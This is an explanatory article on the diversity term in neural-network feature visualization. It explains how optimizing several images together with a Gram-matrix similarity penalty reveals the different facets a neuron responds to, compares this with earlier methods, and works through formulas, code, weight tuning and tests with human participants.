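# The diversity term in feature visualization: showing the different things a neuron responds to

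## Why one optimized image can mislead, and earlier ways to find several

Researchers use feature visualization to find out what a part of a neural network responds to, by generating an image that activates that part strongly. They use it mostly on image classifiers, whose inner parts carry no labels. A single generated image can be genuine and still show only one of the things the part responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) proposed the diversity term in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. With this term added, the method generates several images for the same part at once and lowers their score when they resemble one another.

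The networks discussed here are convolutional: they take in an image as a grid of pixel values and compute a series of layers, each from the one before. A convolutional layer consists of channels. Each channel slides one small filter across the layer below and computes an activation at every position, a number that is high where the filter's pattern occurs. "Neuron" (or "unit") here means one channel, with its activation usually averaged over all positions, unless otherwise specified as a single position or an output class. The classifiers discussed below learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled training photographs and end in 1,000 class neurons, one per category. Olah and his co-authors studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Much of the earlier work used AlexNet or its near-copy CaffeNet, which have five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones (fc6, fc7 and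 fc8), where each neuron has a single activation instead of one per position.

A class neuron for "grocery store" has to activate for both rows of vegetables and a shopfront seen from the car park. These visibly different kinds of input are called the neuron's facets.

### Activation maximization and regularization

The underlying technique, activation maximization, comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They began with the idea of searching a dataset for the inputs that activate a unit most, and then remarked that the restriction to existing inputs was needless. The image itself can be the unknown:

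$$x^* = \arg\max_{x\,:\,\|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron for image $x$, and the constraint fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so that the activation cannot grow just because the contrast does. The search proceeds by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, gives the effect of each pixel on the activation, and every pixel then moves a little in the direction that raises it:

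$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step size $\eta$ is chosen by trial and error. Unlike training, this process changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 such steps per image, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still defines the technique in the same way.

Without constraints, the search mostly produces noise, in the form of fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. The space of possible images is so large that most images satisfying the objective are unrecognizable. Olah and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture also contributes, because layers that skip positions or pool them together put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Researchers therefore use regularization, which restricts the search or biases it towards images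 that a person can interpret. In its simplest form, regularization subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation $a(x)$, so the search maximizes $a(x) - R(x)$.

The penalty may be total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularizers because earlier optimized images had been hard to recognize. Smoothing suppresses real edges along with the noise. Another method is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. The strongest regularizers are learned models of what photographs look like. They give the most realistic pictures, but make it hard to tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or from the learned model. *Zero-Shot Textual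 Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still maximizes activation minus a weighted regularizer, using a method called MACO, which holds the strength of each spatial frequency fixed and optimizes only the phases.

### What optimized images and real ones each hide

The alternative is to look at dataset examples, which are real images that activate the neuron strongly. Searching a dataset can reveal different facets because it can return varied images, and at every level of activation. But a photograph contains many things at once. If a neuron activates for a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The dataset may also lack the informative image. And showing only the nine most activating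 images, as is common, can hide facets just as a single optimized image does, because all nine may belong to one type.

Optimization helps to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. If a neuron responds only to the bird, drawing the branch does not raise the activation. But optimization usually produces just one extreme example. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, note that such an image may leave out features that bring the neuron to, say, 70% of its maximum. The example can also lie far outside the natural range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) found that, in a model that predicts brain responses, an optimized image produced about four times the predicted response in a face-selective area that a portrait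 photograph did.

Borowski and colleagues also showed participants optimized or natural reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized references and 92% with natural ones, where guessing gives 50%. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimized images and 73% for natural ones, so a single image of either kind is a poor guide, especially an optimized one. These percentages probably overstate how well participants understood the channels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows a similar trial that a participant can solve by grouping pictures by subject, without being able to say what the neuron detects.

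### Restarting from new noise

The obvious way to look for different images is to repeat the search from different random noise. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and found that most led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. They found this encouraging, because if a unit has one dominant pattern and the search finds it reliably, that pattern characterizes the unit well.

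*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites the same finding as a problem, reporting that different random starts usually yielded the same final image. The 2009 experiment is weak evidence about modern classifiers, because its networks were small, were not convolutional, and had learned from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or patches of natural images of 12 × 12. With patches of 20 × 20, the search no longer settled on a single optimum. Later work on ImageNet classifiers provides better evidence. Different starts again tended to end in the same composition, even when a learned model of photographs guided the search.

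A single optimized image can also mix several facets. The objective doesn't specify which kind of bell pepper to draw, so one region may develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one. Nguyen and colleagues blamed this for the odd mixtures of colours, scales and object parts in earlier visualizations.

### Steering the search with masks

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, made an early attempt to pull the facets of a class apart. Their starting point was the gradient of a class score with respect to the image $I$, which runs back through the fully connected layers as a product:

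$$W_8^{t}\,\big(m_7 W_7^{\top} m_6 W_6^{\top} m_5\big)\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial I}$$

The $W$ are weight matrices, $W_8^t$ is the row of $W_8$ for the chosen class, and $\Phi$ is the features from the last convolutional layer. Each $m$ is a mask that records which neurons stay active after the network sets negative activations to zero. When all paths through the network are open, the optimized image combines object parts in different styles. Blocking some paths changes which images the optimization can produce.

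To choose which neurons to mask, the team grouped the fc7 activations of training images from one class into clusters, which they called styles. These differed in scale, angle, colour or content. They then applied one style's mask to fc7 while maximizing the class score. In another experiment they drew random masks for fc6 and fc7, imitating dropout, a training technique that switches off half the neurons at each step. When they combined different masks with different starting images, the mask affected the style more than the starting image did, which further suggests that changing the starting noise adds little variety.

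Later papers describe Wei and colleagues' method differently. Olah and colleagues write that it clustered activations over the training set and optimized images towards the cluster centres. Nguyen and colleagues write that it masked the backward pathway and showed only two facets per class neuron. Each account describes half of the procedure. The clusters determine the mask, which steers the optimization, but the method still maximizes the class score rather than closeness to a cluster centre. It was also not limited to two facets. The main illustrations show two styles each of orange and pool table, but Wei and colleagues also found three styles of Angora cat and used them to repaint the head of a Persian.

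### Starting from the average of a cluster

Nguyen and colleagues' method changes only the starting image, not the network. For a given class neuron in CaffeNet, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of that class and recorded each image's fc7 activations, a code of 4,096 numbers. They reduced each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most. They then used t-SNE to place the images on a plane, with similar codes close together, and grouped the points into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle.

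For each of the ten clusters, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre, pixel by pixel. They also tried 1, 50, 100 and 200 images, but 15 worked best. Each average is a blur with the rough colours and layout of one kind of picture. They then ran ordinary activation maximization, regularized with total variation and random shifts, from each blur instead of from noise, which produced ten images.

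For the bell pepper neuron, the images included a single red pepper on white, a group of red ones, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. The images for the grocery store neuron included rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop seen from the car park. Two of the produce images were so specific that the network's top labels for them were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.

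It is not clear why a blurred average works so well. It may supply a colour scheme for the search to fill in, or it may hold faint copies of the original photographs, one of which the search recovers. In tests with blends of two photographs from different clusters, the search usually produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. The result kept the photograph's theme and colours but not details such as the number of ostriches.

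Hidden neurons have no class label, so for each one the team clustered the 1,000 validation images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Neurons in layers 1 and 2 showed no noticeable facets. From layer 3 upwards, the images for one neuron began to differ, at first slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of view, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches far away. This fits the finding that higher layers are invariant to larger changes in the input. The team picked the published examples by hand, so they illustrate the trend but don't measure it.

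The method did not always keep the search near its starting image. When the search started from stuffed or cut-open peppers, it produced whole ones. The neuron may never have come to depend on the stuffing, or the two kinds of picture may share too much shiny skin for the starting image to keep the search from drifting to whole peppers. Whole peppers are also far more common in the training images, which may bias the search toward them. The problem was worse in the hidden fully connected layers. For one fc6 neuron, searches started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended in something like a yellow dog. Nguyen and colleagues examined these layers further in the supplement to the paper's workshop version and reported that the images for such neurons often converged. They tried penalizing distance from the mean image, measured in fc7 code, but preliminary experiments showed no improvement.

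The experimenters set k, the number of facets per neuron, to ten, and they say that finding the true number is an open problem. For a class neuron, the clusters come from images that share a label, whether or not each image strongly activates the neuron. A cluster is therefore a guess about a facet, and the guess may have been wrong for the stuffed peppers.

### Sampling from a generative model

A third approach gives up the search for a single best image and draws samples. In an earlier method from the same group, a generator network turned a short code into a realistic picture, and the search changed the code instead of the pixels. The pictures were good but monotonous. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, they were nearly all close-ups of a flower on green, much like the nine photographs that activated the class neuron most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative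 Networks*, replaced the ascent with a step of three parts:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p(x) + \beta\,\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the two gradient steps. The first term moves towards images that are likely in general, the second moves towards images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and the last adds random noise to keep the image changing. In practice, the steps change the generator's code. The best version needed almost no noise, and the paper attributes that version's greater variety mainly to the learned model of which codes are plausible.

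The same procedure works for hidden neurons. For a neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector, it produced human faces of several types, dog faces, and things that barely resemble a face, such as the windows of a house. Any learned model of photographs can add content of its own, however, so some of this variety may come from the generator rather than the neuron.

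### An objective without difference in it

Olah and colleagues judged that starting from cluster averages had "limited success", though they offered no comparison to support this, and that the generative approach worked very well but could be "a bit tricky". Nguyen and colleagues had rated the cluster-average method, which was their own, much higher. They described it as a simple algorithm that gave better images than any earlier form of activation maximization and a fuller account of each neuron. They conceded that their judgement of image quality was subjective, and they based it on the class neurons, where the method did best. In the 2019 survey, the same three authors applied the phrase "limited success" to the whole group of techniques for obtaining diverse images, including their own and the 2017 diversity term.

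These failures occur because the quantity being maximized doesn't depend on how much one image differs from the next. Cluster averages affect only where each search begins, so ten searches can still end at the same yellow dog. Masks restrict the routes through the network, and sampling relies on a good model of photographs and some random movement. The penalty that failed in the preliminary experiments tied each image to its own starting point without comparing it to the others. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized the images together and added a term to the objective that penalizes similarity between their Gram matrices, a summary of which channels are active together.

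## Computing the diversity term and setting its strength

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert borrowed their measure of similarity from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another by making the Gram matrices of the two alike. The credits of *Feature Visualization* name Alexander Mordvintsev as the one who introduced the diversity term and Chris Olah as the one who refined its use. The procedure for one neuron is:

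1. Start a batch of images, often four, each from its own random noise.
2. Run the batch through the network. Record the chosen neuron's activation for each image, and the activations of all channels in one chosen layer.
3. Form the Gram matrix of that layer for each image.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of every pair of images, and add up the results.
5. Multiply the sum by the diversity weight and subtract it from the activation objective.
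6. Backpropagate to every image, move all of them one small step, and return to step 2.

Each image has to start from different noise. Two identical images have identical gradients, and their similarity is at its maximum, where the slope is zero, so the diversity term could never separate them.

### The two formulas

Let $F_{s,i}$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $s$ of the chosen layer. The Gram matrix of an image is

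$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{s} F_{s,i}\,F_{s,j}$$

The diagonal entry $G_{i,i}$ is large when channel $i$ is strongly active anywhere in the image. The off-diagonal entry $G_{i,j}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are active at the same positions. Layer mixed5a of InceptionV1 has 832 channels, so its matrix has about 690,000 entries, none of which shows where in the image the channels were active.

To compare images $p$ and $q$, the method writes each matrix out as one long vector, $\mathrm{vec}(G)$, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The diversity term is the negative sum of these cosines:

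$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\|\;\|\mathrm{vec}(G_q)\|}$$

The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. With $\lambda$ for the diversity weight and $a(x_p)$ for the neuron's activation on image $p$, the search maximizes

$$\sum_{p} a(x_p) + \lambda\, C_{\text{diversity}}$$

The cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, so the overall strength of the activations doesn't count as a difference between images. Doubling every activation in an image multiplies its Gram matrix by four but doesn't change the cosine.

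The cosine of two Gram matrices lies between 0 and 1, because their dot product is a sum of squares. There is one square for each pairing of a position in the first image with a position in the second, and the number squared is the dot product of the activations at those two positions. The cosine usually can't reach 0, because all the images have to activate the same neuron. If the chosen layer contains that neuron and has no negative activations, the cosine for any two images that activate it is above 0.

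### An example with two channels and two positions

Suppose that the layer has only two channels and two positions. In image A, the first channel has activations (2, 1) and the second has (0, 1). In image B, the first has (1, 0) and the second (1, 2). The Gram matrices are

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

The upper left entry of $G_A$, for instance, is $2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{28}$, and their dot product is $5 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 12$, so the cosine is $12/28$, or about 0.43. In a batch of just these two images, the term is about −0.86, because the pair counts twice.

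Swapping the two positions of image A changes its channels to (1, 2) and (1, 0) but leaves its Gram matrix the same, so the cosine between the Gram matrices of A and its swapped copy is 1. Comparing the raw activations directly, as vectors of four numbers, gives a cosine of 0.67 both between A and its swapped copy and between A and B. The moved pattern and the different mixture of channels are therefore equally unlike A in the direct comparison, while only the different mixture differs from A when the Gram matrices are compared.

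The Gram matrix ignores position, which suits a neuron whose activation is an average over positions. Lucent's *Native Objectives* points out that maximizing such an average tends to repeat the same pattern all over the image. If moving the pattern counted as diversity, the search could lower the penalty by shifting the same curve or patch of fur a few pixels. But the Gram matrix also misses some differences in arrangement that a person might care about. It misses fewer in high layers, where each position covers a large part of the image and a channel may depend on how the parts fit together.

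Other measures are possible, but Olah and colleagues wrote that they "don't have much understanding of their benefits yet". Nguyen and colleagues list one that compares the image being generated with a reference image pixel by pixel, though a shift or a change of colour can then count as a large difference. They also describe getting variety without a similarity measure, by activating a second neuron along with the first. Maximizing a bird neuron with an apron neuron, and then with a candle neuron, gave two distinct pictures of birds. Because the experimenter chooses the variation, the pictures show variations that can still activate the bird neuron, but not which ones would appear if it were maximized alone.

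### Signs, settings and code

The 2017 team published its code as Lucid, a library for TensorFlow. A Lucid notebook that reproduces some of the article's results sets up the objective in one line:

`channel("mixed5a_pre_relu", 9) - 1e2*diversity("mixed5a")`

The first part is the activation of unit 9 in mixed5a, taken before the network sets negative values to zero, so the search has a gradient to follow even while the neuron is inactive. The second is the diversity term at the same layer, with a weight of 100. The run uses four images of 128 × 128 pixels and 512 steps.

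The minus sign is easy to get wrong. The article defines the term as a negative similarity and maximizes it, whereas the notebook subtracts the value of the `diversity` function. The two agree only if the function returns the similarity without a minus sign, because subtracting a negated similarity would reward the images for being alike. A warning printed by the notebook confirms part of the computation by showing that Lucid's objectives file calls a routine that scales its input to length 1. The dot product of two matrices scaled this way is their cosine similarity.

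Lucent, a PyTorch adaptation of Lucid, describes the same objective as a penalty on the cosine similarity between the images' matrices of activation correlations. A question on the PyTorch forum, *How to penalize cosine similarity using torch.nn.CosineSimilarity?*, includes a few lines of PyTorch that do the calculation. Unlike the article's formula, this code divides the sum by the number of images, so with a batch of four, a weight of 100 here has the same effect as a weight of 25 in the article's formula. The code also negates the result and stores it in a variable named `loss`. PyTorch users normally minimize a loss, but minimizing this one directly would make the images more alike, so it works as a penalty only when the user subtracts it from another loss.

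The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the activations. The notebook prints about 745 at the last step, evidently the value of the whole objective. Since the similarity penalty is never negative, the activation alone must be at least that high, so a weight of 100 on cosines between 0 and 1 is moderate. In a network with activations near 1, the same weight would make the diversity term far outweigh the activation. Batch size also matters. Four images form 12 ordered pairs and nine form 72, so even after division by the number of images, the same weight penalizes each image more in the larger batch.

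For the article's longer runs of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues generally used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. They optimized the strengths of waves of different spatial frequencies instead of pixels, and transformed the colours so that they no longer varied together. At every step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped the padding. These general settings don't include a diversity weight. The change of variables may still affect which facets turn up by altering which of several local optima the search reaches, but the team could not tell whether it did this or only sped up the search.

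Neither library is a safe foundation for new work. The software index ecosyste.ms lists Lucid's repository as archived, with its last change in February 2023, and Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, according to its own description. Lucent's status is less clear. Its documentation credits the original adaptation to Lim Swee Kiat and later development to Tom Lieberum, and still describes the project as under active development. But the newest release on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page dates from May 2021, although ecosyste.ms lists a change to the repository in March 2025. A developer who made a separate copy of Lucent to repair it wrote that the original "seems to be abandoned" and fails with the library versions that Google's Colab notebooks install by default.

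Anyone implementing the term can test their code on the example above. It should give 0.43 for images A and B, and 1 for A and its swapped copy. In a full run, the summed similarity should fall as the weight increases from zero. If it rises, the term's sign is wrong.

### Searching for the weight

If the weight is too low, the result is four versions of one image, and if it is too high, the images differ but no longer activate the neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had to choose weights for hundreds of neurons in several networks, which they wanted to compare in an experiment with human participants. They started from the 2017 implementation, with settings that earlier researchers had tuned mostly for GoogLeNet, and found that fixed values did not carry over well to other models. The best weight depended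 on the model and on the neuron's place in it, and in extreme cases it differed between two neurons of the same layer. The paper's first authors judged which weight was best by looking at the images.

They therefore searched for each neuron's weight separately. They first recorded the highest activation from any natural image in the dataset and checked that optimization without the diversity term could beat it. Then they tried a weight of 1 and repeatedly multiplied it by ten until the optimized images no longer activated the neuron as strongly as the best natural image. They then bisected six times between the last weight that worked and the one that failed, and kept the largest weight that worked. If 100 works and 1,000 fails, six halvings leave an interval about 14 wide.

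The number of steps can't stay fixed either, because giving the diversity term more weight slows the ascent. Zimmermann and colleagues ran at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the average size of the gradient over a long window was larger than in the window before, a sign that the gradient had stopped shrinking.

One batch took between 2 and 90 minutes on an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, depending mostly on the width of the layer, because the computation for the diversity term grows with the square of the number of channels. In the example with 100 and 1,000, the search for one neuron needs eleven batches: one without the term, four for the weights from 1 to 1,000, and six for the bisection. That takes between 22 minutes and 16.5 hours.

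The rule makes neurons and networks comparable, as intended. But it also selects the largest weight that meets its condition, and that condition is loose when optimized images activate a neuron far more than natural ones do. If a neuron's optimized image reaches four times the activation of the best photograph, the diversity term may reduce that activation by three quarters before the search stops. The images can then differ in ways unrelated to what the neuron responds to. A user who wants to study a single neuron would do better to look at the images for several weights than to rely only on the largest one the rule allows.

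### Maximizing the smallest distance

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, developed a similar method at about the same time, with a different measure of diversity. They maximized

$$\sum_{p} a(x_p) + \alpha\sum_{p}\log P(x_p) + \lambda\,\min_{p\neq q} d(x_p,x_q)$$

The middle term favours images that a learned model of photographs considers probable. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so it acts only on the closest pair at any moment. The distance $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images' activations in the preceding convolutional layer, with positions kept separate. In the small example, this distance is 2 between A and B and also between A and its swapped copy, so here a moved pattern does count as diversity.

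The team wanted that because they were looking for invariance to position on a fine scale. Their model case was the complex cell of the visual cortex, which responds to stripes of one orientation and spacing wherever the light and dark bands fall. So they maximized a channel at a single position, using an image only as large as that position's receptive field. Averaging the channel over all positions would have built in the tolerance to shifts that they hoped to measure.

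They first tried the method on a simulated complex cell that responded most strongly to one placement of the stripes but reached at least 80% of its maximum response at every placement. Without the diversity term, four of six images converged on the strongest placement. With the term at a suitable weight, the six images spread evenly over the whole range of placements. Ordinary activation maximization would have made this cell look like one that responds to only one placement.

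Cadena and colleagues set the weight by repeatedly doubling it from 0.02 to 20.48 and keeping the largest value at which the average activation stayed above a threshold. For the image classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-50, they chose the threshold by eye, at 90% of the activation reached without the diversity term. This rule needs no natural images, and it is stricter than Zimmermann and colleagues' rule whenever optimized images activate the neuron much more strongly than photographs do.

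For the 256 channels of one early layer of VGG-19, the smallest distance between images in the batch grew at least twofold and up to a hundredfold within the 90% limit. A network with the same architecture but random weights showed no comparable growth, so the tolerance came from training and not from a search flexible enough to find variety in any network. The hundredfold figure needs some care because it is a ratio to the smallest distance without the term, which is tiny when two images have converged, and because the search was maximizing that same distance.

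The differences between the images also showed what kinds of variation each channel tolerated. One channel responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the position and orientation of the lines. Another needed a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, but the shape's size and colour could vary. The team found that the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 were far less tolerant of changes in the position and orientation of lines. A Gram matrix would have worked poorly for the grid channel because it barely changes when the grid moves.

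### Why a sum over pairs can reward duplicates

Cadena and colleagues used the smallest distance because a large average distance doesn't guarantee that the images cover the whole range. A batch can have a large average even if it splits into two distant groups of near-copies. A short calculation, not from their paper, shows that the summed cosine of 2017 has the same weakness.

Take four images and suppose that their Gram matrices, scaled to length 1, can vary only along an arc of 90 degrees. No two Gram matrices can be further apart than that, because their cosine is never negative. Compare two arrangements:

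| Positions on the arc | Cosines of the six pairs | Sum over ordered pairs | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0° |
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 0.87, 0.87, 0.87, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 7.2 | 30° |

The sum is lower for the two pairs of duplicates, so the diversity term scores them as more diverse than four different images. This happens because the cosine is nearly flat around 0 degrees and steep near 90. Moving two nearly identical images slightly apart barely lowers their cosine, while moving two nearly perpendicular images the last few degrees to 90 lowers it much more. Measuring diversity by the smallest angle between any two images would reverse the ranking.

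A real layer has hundreds of channels, so four Gram matrices can often move apart in separate directions, and the sum then does not favour duplicates. The risk of duplicates is greatest when the images a neuron responds to vary along a single line, such as a gradual change from one colour or size to another. The batch may then show both ends twice and nothing in between, and a reader could mistake the two ends for separate facets. Four images give only six cosines to inspect, and a value close to 1 indicates a duplicate that can't be seen from the sum alone.

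## Reading the images and checking them against real ones

A batch of optimized images shows what can activate a neuron, but a claim about what the neuron responds to needs an experiment. The approach in *Feature Visualization* is to form a hypothesis that fits the images, predict which real images will activate the neuron if the hypothesis is right, and check the prediction against real images. Several optimized images rule out more alternative hypotheses than one can.

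### Fur, curves and balls

A single optimized image can mislead, as it does for unit 143 of layer mixed4a. The image contains eyes and only downward-curving edges, so a viewer would probably conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images with the diversity term. Some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so they widened their hypothesis from dog heads to fur texture.

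The two hypotheses predict different responses to photographs. If the unit responds to dog heads, a close-up of a dog's flank or anything that isn't an animal should activate it only weakly. If it responds to fur texture, the flank should activate it about as strongly as the head. The dataset examples broadly supported the fur hypothesis. They also included a spoon with a colour and texture close to those of dog fur, which is hard to explain with any version of the dog-head hypothesis. The spoon isn't fur either, so the unit seems to respond to a texture and colour that fur usually has. Measuring the activations again on greyscale versions of the photographs would show how much the colour matters.

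This argument relies on what the diverse images leave out. If an image without eyes activates the unit strongly, eyes aren't necessary for strong activation. An image with eyes is much weaker evidence that they are necessary, because the eyes may be there for some other reason.

For unit 97 of the same layer, the diversity term produced four different curved patterns. The patterns suggest that the unit responds to curves in general, and simple drawings can test this hypothesis as well as photographs can. If it is right, arcs of every orientation and radius should activate the unit, and straight lines should not. Drawings can also include curves that fall between the four patterns. If arcs at some orientations don't activate the unit, the hypothesis is too broad.

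The images for unit 9 of mixed5a show several kinds of ball, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to balls despite their varied appearance. It might instead respond to anything round with a regular surface pattern. The optimized images fit both explanations, but measuring the unit's response to photographs of oranges, globes and wheels could show which is right.

The images in a dataset that activate a neuron most can reveal a surprise like the spoon, but they can't show what activates the neuron moderately, or whether it stays inactive when the hypothesis predicts it should. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) did a fuller check on a neuron that responds to Donald Trump in CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. They collected about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees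 and sorted them by hand into categories. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations related to Trump. They also searched the web for photographs of various people speaking at a microphone and measured the neuron's activation for each person. This second test is stricter because they chose the pictures by content before they knew the activations.

### Details the neuron does not need

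Olah and colleagues admit that the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways.

An added eye is probably an easy way to lower the similarity penalty. It activates channels that are barely active in the other images, which changes the Gram matrix, and a small eye reduces the chosen neuron's activation only slightly. Such a detail is likely to appear in only one or two images of the batch and to match nothing in the dataset examples. One check is to repeat the run from the same starting noise with a lower diversity weight. A detail that disappears as soon as the weight falls is suspect, though a real facet may also need some diversity pressure to appear. A more direct test is to paint over the eye with the average colour around it. If the activation barely changes, the neuron wasn't responding to the eye.

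It also helps to measure each image's activation separately. The objective sums the activations across the batch, so three strong images can hide a weak one that no longer shows anything the neuron responds to. Useful comparisons are the activation reached without the diversity term and that of the photograph that activates the neuron most.

A high activation doesn't guarantee a meaningful image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes optimized images for channels of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. The images for one channel reached an activation of 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but showed a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Those for another channel reached 11.7, against a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, but some were noise that changed with the random seed. A diversity term could count such noise as variety.

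In low layers, the diversity term may cause a different problem by obscuring the orientation a neuron responds to. The photographs that Borowski and colleagues used as reference images suggest that unit 189 of mixed3a distinguishes horizontal from vertical stripes, but the lines in its optimized images seemed to run in random directions. The team suspected that the diversity term contributed, along with settings that nobody had tuned for the layer. A user can check a unit's orientation preference by drawing stripes at a series of angles and measuring the activation for each.

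The unnatural differences are visible in the images of balls, where the term doesn't neatly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls. It rewards any difference in the channels, whether or not that difference separates one kind of object from another, so counting the images in a batch doesn't give the number of facets. To find out whether the unit responds to golf balls, the user has to collect photographs of golf balls and measure the unit's activations on them. Olah and colleagues concede that methods based on a dataset, such as Wei and colleagues' clusters, can split facets more naturally, but add that these methods may reveal less about how the network will behave on different data.

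### Naming the facet

A user who already knows which facet to look for can ask for it by name. Goh and colleagues developed a method for this, faceted feature visualization, which builds on Olah's work on diversity. The user first collects images of a theme, such as faces or text, and trains a linear probe to tell them from ordinary photographs. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation in a lower layer by a weight and adds up the results. The search then maximizes

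$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the lower layer's activations for image $x$, $f$ is the rest of the network up to the chosen neuron, $w$ is the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The first term is ordinary activation maximization. In the second, the gradient $\nabla f$ gives the effect of each lower activation on the neuron, so multiplying it by the activation estimates how much that activation contributes. With a probe for faces, the second term rewards images that activate the neuron through face-like activations, and a face in the corner that contributes nothing to the neuron adds little to the term.

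Naming a facet works better than using a diversity term when the facets are very different from each other and the user can guess what they are. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comic drawings of him and to the written word "spider". With a diversity term, all four images could show costumes in different poses and colours, because those differences already lower the penalty. A probe for text directs the search to the written word. The same probe works for every neuron whose activation depends on the lower layer the probe uses, which makes it easy to compare many neurons on one facet.

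The diversity term is better than naming a facet when the facets are unknown. Few people would have thought to train a probe for fur with upward-curving edges. Naming a facet can also mislead, because the probe's term in the objective may produce a face even for a neuron that hardly responds to faces. Users can check for this by looking at the neuron's own term separately and measuring the neuron's activation for real faces.

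### Tests with people

Three experiments measured how well people can predict a neuron's activation after seeing optimized images. The main conditions in all three used nine such images, made with the diversity term.

In the first test, Borowski and colleagues had ten people with experience of convolutional networks judge 45 channels by choosing between two photographs. For reference, they saw nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least. They chose correctly 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with optimized ones, but did little better than chance with no reference images. Their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer with optimized images than with natural ones.

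A second round with 23 participants, including laypeople, varied the number of reference images. When participants saw nine strongly activating images and nine of the least activating ones, instead of a single strongly activating image, accuracy rose from 73% to 91% for photographs and from about 65% to 72% for optimized images. The diversity term may have contributed to the gain for optimized images, but its effect can't be separated from the other changes. The team used the term only when it showed several images, so the number of images, the least activating examples and the term all changed together. Accuracy improved more for photographs, which used no such term.

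Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the idea that optimized images isolate what causes an activation. If so, people who have seen these images should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph affects the activation. The team took photographs that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a 90 × 90 pixel square. In one copy, the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other it left the activation as high as possible. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought had the higher activation.

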